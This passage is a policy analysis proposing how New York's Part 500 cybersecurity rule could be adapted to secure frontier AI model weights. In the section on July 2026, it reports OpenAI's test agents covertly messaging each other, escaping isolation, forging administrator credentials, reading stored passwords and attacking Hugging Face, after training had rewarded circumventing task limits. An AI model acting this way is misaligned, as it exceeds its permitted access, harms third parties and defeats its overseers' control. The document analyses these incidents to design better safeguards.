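Proposals in Congress have moved quickly from replacing the state laws toward adding to them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have blocked state laws on the subject for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 they and other sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one aim of the bill was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

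The July bill went further on security than any of New York's current provisions. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would have to cover the cybersecurity of model weights. Developers would have to report theft of weights or unauthorized access to them, even if no injury resulted. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that broke its framework for a month could owe $30 million.

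The summary doesn't specify the minimum requirements. The official might have required developers to encrypt their weights, which would create a named control, or only required frameworks to discuss encryption, which would be close to what DIGIT can probably do already.

The bill required two kinds of outside checks. Large developers, meaning those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, needed a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending also had to retain a licensed *independent verification organization*, which would have access to unredacted records at any time and judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. This second check could find that a developer's plan was poor, while a compliance audit could find only that the developer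 hadn't followed it.

The test for "good enough" was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That test is hard to apply to the security of model weights, because almost any theft risk looks acceptable if the verifier expects the model to cure diseases. A better test would be whether stronger protection was worth its cost.

In exchange, the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to the summary, it was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. A state rule requiring developers to encrypt weights doesn't clearly belong to any of those categories, so it might have survived, but developers would have challenged it.

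Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it no longer preempts stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government-set standards. Neither of these two bills would preempt stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

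None of these bills is law, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless Congress passes them within weeks, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

The White House may act against the state laws sooner. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and DWT thinks New York's and California's could be prime targets. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

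Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The RAISE Act, which does not itself require audits, takes effect the next day.

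## What would a version for AI developers contain?

The state laws on frontier AI set no minimum level of security for model weights. New York's legislature could authorize DFS to write a rule for developers that sets one, and Part 500 would be the obvious text to start from.

A hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees and one unreleased model can show how well the regulation fits. The model's weights take up one terabyte, and the developer keeps copies in three data centers. The developer also runs thousands of AI agents, which write code and conduct experiments with little supervision.

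### What the rule should protect

If this developer were a covered entity, its weights would already be nonpublic information, because their theft would do material harm to its business. But that test could stop covering weights that are still dangerous. If the developer retired the model in 2028 because a cheaper one worked better, theft of the old weights would do it almost no harm, yet the old model might still help somebody make a biological weapon. A rule for developers should therefore explicitly cover the weights of frontier models, whether or not their theft would harm the developer. It could exempt weights that the developer has already published. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), probably the best-known work on the subject, leaves those out because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless.

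The rule should also cover the file of model weights, whatever product the developer builds on it. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, while Fable 5 has more filters that block dangerous requests. The filters are separate software, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without any filters. A rule limited to "unreleased" models might not protect that file.

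Developers have other secrets, such as techniques that improve training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these generally can't be isolated as a single file, and that some take only a brief conversation to pass on. Controls designed for a huge file won't protect them. These techniques could stay under the existing definition of business information, with ordinary limits on access.

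### The rule, section by section

The table gives a possible developer's version of the main provisions. The wording is only an illustration, and no agency has proposed it.

| Part 500 provision | Version for the developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CISO and board (500.4) | The same | None |
| Penetration tests (500.5) | Each test includes an attempt to copy the weights | Small |
| Access rights (500.7) | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard | Small |
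| Risk assessment (500.9) | An update before each new frontier model goes into use, inside the company or outside | Small |
| Vendors (500.11) | Covers anyone who can run an unreleased model | Moderate |
| Multi-factor authentication (500.12) | The same for people, with a separate duty for AI agents | Large |
| Inventory and disposal (500.13) | Lists every copy of the weights and requires deletion of unneeded ones | Moderate |
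| Monitoring (500.14) | Central logging for every developer, whatever its size | Small |
| Encryption (500.15) | Adds protection for weights in use | Large |
| Response plans (500.16) | Name who can stop a model, and when they must | Moderate |
| Incident notice (500.17) | Covers any unauthorized copying of weights | Large |
| Annual filing (500.17) | The same | None |

Some provisions, such as the inventory requirement, only need to apply to different assets. Part 500 requires a list of information systems, so a developer could comply with a list of servers that didn't show which ones held model weights. A version for AI developers should require a list of every copy of the weights, including *checkpoints*, the versions of a model saved during training. As RAND points out, thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

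Developers do lose track of copies of their models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible. OpenAI said it then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down on July 29. The speaker in an undated FAR.AI talk, *Security*, mentions that model weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

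Part 500 also requires firms to dispose of data they no longer need, but the New York State Department of Financial Services limited that duty to personal and health information. A developer could keep hundreds of old checkpoints without violating it. Extending the duty to model weights would be an easy way to leave thieves fewer targets.

The access rules carry over almost word for word, since they limit users to what their jobs require. It is harder to decide how many people should have access to a model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. To ease this disagreement, RAND suggests software that lets researchers run and study a model without direct access to the weights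 file. A rule could require such software and let the developer's risk assessment determine how many people have access.

Part 500 requires central logging only for Class A companies, and a developer with 150 employees might not be one. A version for AI developers should require it for anyone holding frontier weights. Even Anthropic, a leading developer, hasn't finished this work. The August commentary highlights an admission that the company's offline monitoring doesn't cover all employees or all usage on its sensitive computing clusters. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all critical development work and uses AI to search them for threats.

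The vendor section needs a wider definition of "service provider" than Part 500's, which includes an outside company only if it has access to nonpublic information. A company that tests a model over the internet may never see the weights, but it can still cause a security incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because of a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup. In another case, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights in that case, so a vendor rule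 limited to weights would not have covered it.

### Where Part 500 doesn't fit

Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication for "any individual" who accesses a system. An AI agent isn't an individual, and it has no fingerprint or phone. It logs in with a digital key or token, which usually works for whoever holds it. The duty to monitor "authorized users" has a similar problem, because the definition of that term uses "agent" to mean a person who acts for the firm.

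The limits on privileged accounts work better because they cover *service accounts*, which software uses to log in. A version for AI developers could build on these limits by giving each AI agent its own identity and a credential that expires quickly and works from only one machine. A copied credential would then be nearly useless to another agent or a hacker.

Part 500 requires encryption of data in storage and data crossing external networks. But a chip has to decrypt model weights to calculate with them, so the weights of a popular model are unencrypted on the chips all day. The rule also leaves out traffic inside a data center, where weights move among thousands of chips.

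The main remedy is *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to isolate data from the rest of the machine while the chip processes it. An intruder who controls the machine then can't simply read the weights from its memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, although it wasn't ready for production use in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, report that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that chipmakers don't promise to stop physical attacks. It would therefore be premature for a rule to demand perfect protection in use. The rule could require confidential computing where suitable hardware exists and let the CISO approve a compensating control elsewhere.

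Part 500's backup requirement could do harm if DFS applied it to model weights without changes. Firms must copy essential information and store it offsite, which helps a bank that loses its records. But each backup of an AI developer's weights is another copy that could be stolen, and no backup can undo a theft. One encrypted backup would probably be enough. Encryption works well for a backup because nobody needs to run the model from it.

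The 72-hour notice needs a new trigger, since someone can copy the weights without interrupting the developer's operations. A developer that has signed the European code would have to tell the EU's AI Office about the theft, and New York could argue that this triggers Part 500's separate requirement to report incidents that must be disclosed to a government body. But the code is voluntary, so the argument is shaky. It would be simpler to require notice within 72 hours after a developer determines that someone has, or probably has, copied frontier weights without permission.

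### RAND's five security levels

A list of controls doesn't specify how strong the protection should be. RAND defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop, and each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Physical security keys, monitoring of weight copies |
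| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

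Most of the controls that Part 500 names belong to RAND's first two security levels. A developer that fully complied with the current rule would probably be near SL2, where RAND considers insiders one of the biggest remaining risks.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed only over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable governments. A drafter could reasonably name the controls for SL1 and SL2 and leave more of the controls at higher levels to a documented choice. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a rule shouldn't just copy them.

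In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A nonprofit task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chips. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's CISO and Anthropic's deputy CISO, with a caveat that this doesn't imply endorsement.

Nobody publicly states which level developers meet now, so the FAR.AI speaker could offer only a personal estimate. The best public evidence from Anthropic is its roadmap, which sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Most hackers are amateurs or opportunists, so a company at SL2 could honestly describe itself that way. Anthropic adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", which is a fair admission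 but gives an examiner nothing to measure.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic's more specific recommendation for the whole industry names RAND's SL4 and calls for defenses against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon.

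Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees and board. Under a rule like Part 500, examiners could also read the full version and check which improvements the company had finished.

A New York rule could require every developer to plan, at a minimum, for the attackers in SL3, which include crime syndicates and the developer's own staff. The developer's risk assessment would determine whether it also had to plan for attacks by governments. Like the European code, this would let a developer save money by deciding that no government is interested in its model.

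### A limit on copying speed

One control specific to AI is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, because the weights are so large. Copying a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 125 megabytes (1 gigabit) per second, but 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second. The lower speed would give the security team more than a week to notice a theft in progress.

Developers can therefore limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which security specialists call *egress limiting*. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, a thief can't steal more than that over the network. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so it holds even if nobody detects the intruder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses egress limiting.

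RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about this control. Some called it incredibly useful, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right, depending on the model.

Language models produce text in *tokens*, pieces of words that average about four bytes each. A user receiving 50 tokens per second would therefore need 200 bytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would be enough for 5,000 simultaneous users, more than twice the imagined developer's entire staff. But a public service with a million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes per second, which is fast enough to send out a terabyte in 83 minutes.

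The developer could divide the public service among 1,000 separate groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and a limit of 200 kilobytes per second on outgoing data. An intruder who controlled one group would need 58 days to copy the weights, but one who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and finish in 83 minutes. Egress limiting is therefore a strong protection for an unreleased model with few users. For a popular model, its value depends on preventing an intruder in one group from reaching the others.

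If New York wanted to require this control as a fixed mandate, the clause might read, "No facility that holds frontier model weights may send out more than 1 megabyte of data per second."

A disclosure duty might read: "A developer shall publish a description of how it limits the data leaving systems that hold frontier model weights."

A hybrid clause would be longer:

"A developer shall limit outbound data so that copying a complete set of weights would take at least 30 days, or three times as long as the developer needs to detect and stop the copying, whichever is longer. The developer shall measure its detection time in a realistic test at least once a year. The CISO may approve in writing a reasonably equivalent or more secure compensating control, and shall review it yearly and before each new model goes into use."

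The 30 days and the factor of three are judgments that a regulator would have to defend. The table compares the results.

| | Fixed mandate | Disclosure duty | Hybrid clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to copy 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | Depends on the developer | At least 30 days |
| Time to copy 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | Depends on the developer | At least 30 days |
| Time to copy 10 terabytes | 116 days | Depends on the developer | At least 30 days |
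| Effect on a popular public service | It would have to shut down | None | It would need a compensating control |
| What an examiner checks | The limit on the equipment | Whether practice matches the description | The limit, the detection test and any approval |
| Easiest way to weaken it | Use a smaller version of the model | Write a vague description | Run an easy detection test |

The fixed mandate is the easiest to check but protects small models the least, and small models can also be dangerous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) raises a related problem, since a compressed model takes less time to copy under any fixed speed limit. Under the hybrid clause, the developer would have to lower its limit to keep the copying time the same.

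The disclosure duty would inform the public most if developers published the exact limit, but a thief could then work slowly enough to stay under it. A cautious developer would therefore redact the number, and the public would learn only that some limit exists.

The hybrid clause gives a developer with slow detection a tighter limit. If detection took 20 days, copying a terabyte would have to take at least 60 days, which would limit the connection to about 193 kilobytes per second. Cutting detection to 10 days would double that limit, so researchers who wanted a faster connection would have a reason to support the security team's budget. But the developer designs and runs the test, so the clause would do little good without an examiner who understood the test.

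### Would these duties have helped in July 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because it involved a frontier developer, an unreleased model and no human attacker. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking exam, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all install programs from the same internal software library. OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

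- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving one another messages in the library and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the exam and advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
- **July 5:** Responders found that agents had gained administrator powers over the library. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7.
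- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19 and 20:** An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led staff to connect its agents with the attack.

The evaluation organization METR sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the exam was scored. The investigators didn't examine the break-in to OpenAI's own network or the company's response, so the only evidence on those comes from OpenAI.

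Multi-factor authentication for individuals would have made no difference, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the library and they later forged administrator credentials. A separate, short-lived identity for each agent would have made this harder and let responders see which agents were involved. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but the agents still got out.

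Yearly penetration tests would have been too slow, because the agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuild. They used a previously unknown flaw, which scans for known weaknesses couldn't have found. On July 19, however, agents used a recently published flaw to get deeper into OpenAI's network, so the duty to fix known weaknesses in a "timely" way would have applied. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research systems continuously, which is a better standard than yearly tests for a company that runs agents like these.

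The most relevant duty in Part 500, to have an incident response plan, is also one of the least specific. OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings in May, June and early July, but the people who received them didn't stop the tests permanently. According to OpenAI, leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages. Part 500 requires the plan to set out who makes which decisions, but a developer could comply with a plan that dealt only with human hackers.

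The AI version should require a plan for the developer's own models, with stated triggers for stopping them. OpenAI has since written a similar plan for itself, which expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although the company is judging its own fix with hindsight.

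Part 500's incident notice would have come too late. The rule is designed for attacks on the reporting firm, but most of the harm fell on Hugging Face. The July 19 break-in to OpenAI's own network probably would have required notice, because agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster of machines. But the attack on Hugging Face was over by then. The RAISE Act, which mainly covers deaths and injuries, probably wouldn't have required a report.

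The rule DFS proposed in 2022 and later dropped, which required notice of every break-in to a privileged account, would have worked better. Responders found the administrator-level break-in on July 5, so OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A regulator might not have understood the report in time, but could at least have asked why testing had already resumed. The industry's objection that the rule would produce trivial reports is weaker here, because an AI agent with unauthorized administrator powers is rarely a trivial matter.

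The limit on copying speed would hardly have slowed this attack. Stolen passwords and commands are tiny, and even the 731-megabyte private dataset the agents downloaded would take only about 12 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. The attack's timing still matters for the weights, because almost 11.5 days passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the alert on July 19. An intruder copying weights at 1 megabyte per second for that long would have copied 99% of a terabyte. Under the fixed mandate, staff would have had less than two hours after the alert to stop the copying before it finished, and OpenAI didn't take its first containment measures until July 20. With detection that slow, the hybrid clause would have required a copying time of at least 34 days.

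RAND's security levels concern theft of model weights, so a developer could reach a high level and still fail to stop its agents from attacking somebody else. The rule would need to name a separate control for this, such as two independent barriers between the internet and any model the developer tests without safeguards. OpenAI is adopting two layers of network isolation for its riskiest work.

Even that may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who studied the incident think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their tasks, and Part 500 doesn't cover how a company trains its software.

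Part 500 requires response plans to cover root-cause analysis, but the firm investigates itself. METR wants independent investigators who can rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A rule for AI developers could require them to give independent investigators this access after any serious incident, with the findings going to DIGIT.

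## Would a hybrid rule work better than fixed mandates or disclosure?

A hybrid rule is probably the best of the three designs for protecting model weights, provided the regulator employs people who understand the systems they examine. If it can't hire them, a short list of fixed mandates would probably work better.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use Part 500 as a template for frontier AI developers. DFS and law firms have written about the rule and AI, but only as they affect banks and insurers that use AI or defend themselves against it. The case for applying the rule's design to AI developers therefore rests on comparison, mostly with industries such as meat packing and chemicals, where regulators have required firms to plan their own safeguards since the 1990s.

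### When firms should plan their own safeguards

A regulator can tell a firm which equipment or methods to use, or it can set a result and leave the methods to the firm. It can also require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, an approach called management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that this approach is most useful when results are hard to measure and firms differ or their technology changes quickly. According to the paper, a regulator should set the result if results are easy to measure, and can safely prescribe methods if firms are similar and their technology is stable.

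Meat plants are a good example. American inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to ship before the results arrive. The plants also varied too much for one set of instructions. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) told each plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, and keep records showing it stayed within the limits.

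Results are even harder to measure for model weights. A regulator could forbid developers to let anyone steal their weights, but a careful thief leaves no sign, and years without a known theft might only mean that nobody capable had tried. If the regulator did learn of a theft, it would be too late to protect the weights.

It is less clear whether AI developers are alike. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation for AI mainly because its uses and harms are so varied, from car crashes to biased hiring. That argument is weaker for stolen weights, because a handful of companies keep the same kind of file on similar chips, and thieves would use similar methods against all of them. But the technology changes quickly. For instance, confidential computing wasn't ready for production use in 2024, and a sensible rule written then would already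 need revision.

So developers are fairly similar to one another at any given time, but each changes considerably within two years. That suggests the rule should specify controls that change slowly, such as secure log-ins and encrypted backups, and require developers to write plans for the rest. The theory allows such mixtures. The USDA combined its planning requirement with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's legal authority.

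In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different method, placing each possible duty on a spectrum from broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules. They argue that duties to test models for dangerous abilities should stay general because the testing methods are immature, while duties to report information can be quite specific. They put security controls somewhere in the middle, since security depends heavily on implementation details and nobody knows how well some AI-specific defenses work, but national security experts already know a great deal that applies.

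They expected the rules to become more specific as good practices became established. The European code has since listed controls for model weights, and several leading developers have signed it, so a rule written today could be more specific than one written in 2024.

### The three designs compared

The table applies the same five tests to each design.

| Test | Fixed mandate | Disclosure law | Hybrid rule |
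|---|---|---|---|
| Technical change | Controls stay the same until the regulator amends the rule | Developers can change their practices at once, for better or worse | Named controls age, but developers must update their plans |
| Checking compliance | Easy for simple controls | Easy to check publication, hard to check practice | Easy for named controls, hard for plans |
| State attackers | Good only if the regulator names the right controls | No minimum protection | Good only if the rule states which attackers to stop |
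| Cost | High where a control fits badly | Low | Moderate for developers, high for the regulator |
| Harm to others | The regulator weighs it when choosing controls | The developer decides how much it matters | The developer must consider it, but can underweight it |

Fixed mandates suit a danger that nobody can reverse. A bank that shows poor judgment can compensate its customers and improve, but a developer can't recall stolen weights, so a regulator has good reason to insist on certain protections without waiting for the developer to agree. Cost is also a weaker objection here, because a control that would ruin a six-person brokerage is affordable for a company that spends billions on computing. Some mandates are also easy to check. For example, an inspector with modest training can confirm whether staff use physical security keys.

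The regulator could require the wrong things. Schuett and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where regulators began with detailed rules to limit the risk of a meltdown. The rules didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and critics still found them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved toward broader principles. Nuclear regulators had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with much less expertise than the companies they oversee, so they are more likely to require the wrong things.

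Disclosure is the quickest design to put into practice. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, calls transparency requirements the proposal's most "build-ready" part, because developers and lawmakers already have templates. Disclosure also lets researchers and rival companies compare what developers do, and it gives a regulator facts it can use if it later writes stricter rules. It costs little and rarely stops a developer from trying a better defense.

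Sometimes it is enough to require companies to study a problem and report on it. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals study how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out their plans. According to Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But using fewer chemicals often saves money, whereas an isolated computer network for model weights mostly costs money and slows researchers down, so AI developers would have less reason to act on what they learned.

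Disclosure also works poorly when the important facts have to stay secret. Khan wants a fixed list of contents, a confidential full version for the regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions. These changes would improve disclosure, but none sets a minimum level of security.

A hybrid rule uses developers' knowledge of their own systems while still requiring basic controls. It is also less work for the regulator than writing every control itself. Schuett and colleagues argue that judging whether a company's practices are adequate is significantly easier than specifying them in advance. A hybrid rule may also be easier to coordinate across borders, which would help a developer regulated by both New York and the European Union. In comments to the US national cyber director, Columbia University (2024) wrote that duties to follow general principles or management processes are generally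 easier to harmonize than "performance-based" rules.

### What the evidence adds

Thaw (2014) makes the most direct comparison in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, a study of 2,107 data breaches at American organizations from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 were in health care and finance, where federal rules already required security plans, and the other 1,297 were in industries without such rules. During the decade, most states began requiring organizations of all kinds to tell people about breaches, usually with an exemption for encrypted data. Thaw classes these laws as "directive" because the exemption was in effect an instruction to encrypt.

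Reports of breaches rose as the state laws spread, then began to fall around the summer of 2008. They fell about four times faster in the industries that had no earlier rules. Thaw concludes that planning rules and breach laws together may be up to four times as effective as breach laws alone. The theory is that health care and finance had already fixed many of their problems under the earlier rules, so they had less room to improve.

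The slower decline could also mean that hospitals and banks responded less to the new laws, or that attackers had become more interested in them. The decline in health care and finance also wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), so these industries may not have improved at all. The figure of four is therefore too uncertain to rely on. Thaw's interviews with security chiefs are more useful. They suggest that the breach laws reduced organizations' reliance on technical professionals, while the federal planning rules increased it. A rule that gives more influence to people who understand security has a decent chance of improving security, particularly at an AI company where researchers want fast, broad access.

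There is also some evidence on New York's own rule. *What Work?*, a Georgia Tech study of natural experiments in cybersecurity policy, finds that regulation like DFS's can meaningfully reduce breaches, but that the effect doesn't generalize across settings. It may therefore not carry over to frontier AI, which is a very different setting.

Results from other industries are mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite studies linking planning rules to less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses, but warn that good results are "never guaranteed". In an earlier work, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the benefits unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" for planning rules to become the mainstay of environmental protection. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep named controls in a rule for AI developers.

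### Developers have a reason to plan cheaply

A developer that chooses its own safeguards is likely to choose too few, because other people would suffer much of the harm from stolen weights.

Suppose an isolated network would cost a developer $150 million. It would reduce the developer's expected losses from theft by $50 million and everyone else's by $400 million. The network is worth building, but the developer would lose $100 million by building it.

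In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out a plan only if *M* + *P* is greater than zero, where *M* is what the firm gains from the plan after its costs and *P* is the penalty it expects if it doesn't carry it out. In this example *M* is minus $100 million, so the expected penalty has to exceed $100 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing the missing network, the fine has to exceed $200 million.

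The RAISE Act's maximum of $3 million is far too low for that. The European maximum would be enough for a company with $10 billion in revenue, if regulators were willing to impose it. A fixed mandate needs adequate penalties just as much, since a developer could save money by ignoring a $150 million mandate and paying a $3 million fine.

The same problem affects planning. Suppose the developer suspects that a $2 million study will recommend the network, which it would then have to build. Doing the study would cost it $102 million in total, so it will avoid the study unless it expects an even larger penalty for skipping it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if a regulator penalizes firms only for failing to carry out their plans, firms may stop making useful plans or hide what they have learned. The RAISE Act could have a similar effect because it holds developers to whatever they choose to publish.

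Part 500 only partly deals with this. A firm's risk assessment must cover harm to other organizations and critical infrastructure. But the New York State Department of Financial Services tells the firm to prioritize fixing weaknesses by "the risk they pose to the covered entity". A developer following that instruction could wait until last to fix a flaw that exposes a retired model, even if that model could help someone build a weapon.

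A rule for developers should add risk to the public to that sentence. More importantly, it should specify which attackers the developer's security has to stop. The developer would still choose how to stop them, but could no longer decide that doing so wasn't worth the money.

### Criminals and governments

Part 500's named controls are mainly good at stopping criminals, but the thieves who most want frontier weights may work for foreign governments. Copying the current list of controls wouldn't solve this problem.

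A bank-style list of required controls would still help, because government hackers also use stolen passwords and unpatched software when they can. Closing these easy routes forces them to spend more time and take more risks. But the list alone would leave a determined intelligence service with many other ways to break in.

A fixed mandate would be better only if its drafters knew what stops such attackers, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about that. Schuett and colleagues suggest drawing on the national security community, which has experience many companies lack in dealing with state attackers. Some of that community's knowledge is classified, and New York has no intelligence agency, so DIGIT would depend on federal help. Khan notes that even the federal government lacks usable arrangements, including clearances and data sharing, for bringing classified intelligence into its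 evaluations of AI models. DIGIT would presumably find this harder.

Disclosure is the weakest design against government hackers, because a developer can't publicly describe its defenses in detail without helping an intelligence service plan an attack. Under a hybrid rule, the developer can show its plan privately to examiners. It might be safer for them to read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices without taking copies.

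Perhaps no rule design would stop the most capable governments from stealing weights if they made it a top priority. A rule could still make theft slower, costlier and easier to detect, which would be valuable if the weights become less important within a year or two.

### Thousands of banks and a handful of developers

DFS supervises more than 3,000 institutions. They suffer breaches every year, so the department can learn which failures are common and adjust its rule. Frontier AI has perhaps five leading developers and few known breaches. An AI regulator might wait a decade for enough thefts to learn from, and even one theft could be a disaster.

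The difference in numbers does weaken the case for copying a rule whose details came from experience with banks. A regulator of AI developers would need to learn from events more common than theft, such as failed break-ins, staged attacks and access that someone forgot to remove. Thaw (2015) argues in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* that a law requiring notice only when a breach creates a risk of harm should presume in favor of notification. The RAISE Act does nearly the opposite for weights, because it doesn't require notice until someone is dead or injured.

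But having few developers also makes close supervision practical. Coglianese and Lazer explain that regulators can approve plans in advance, keep them on file, or check them later during inspections. Canada's better-funded regulator approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, but the American agency had too few staff to do so for so many plants. With five developers, New York could easily read every plan before it took effect.

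If four examiners spent 12 weeks a year at each of five developers, DIGIT would need about five full-time examiners. DFS would need about 3,000 to give every institution it regulates the same attention. Part 500 leaves much to private judgment partly because DFS can't study each firm closely, a reason that mostly doesn't apply to AI developers.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Khan thinks government-run assessments could be faster to set up than a new industry of private assessors, and more independent. But examiners who spend all year with five companies may come to share their views or hope for jobs there. Rotating examiners between developers, and making them wait before joining one, would reduce this risk.

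### Whether examiners can judge what they see

Executives can certify a weak plan as easily as a strong one, so someone outside the company has to be able to tell the difference. Food regulation shows the risk of relying on plans that no outsider can evaluate.

The USDA had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but many had spent their careers examining carcasses by sight and smell. Coglianese and Lazer describe a 2002 government report that found on-site inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

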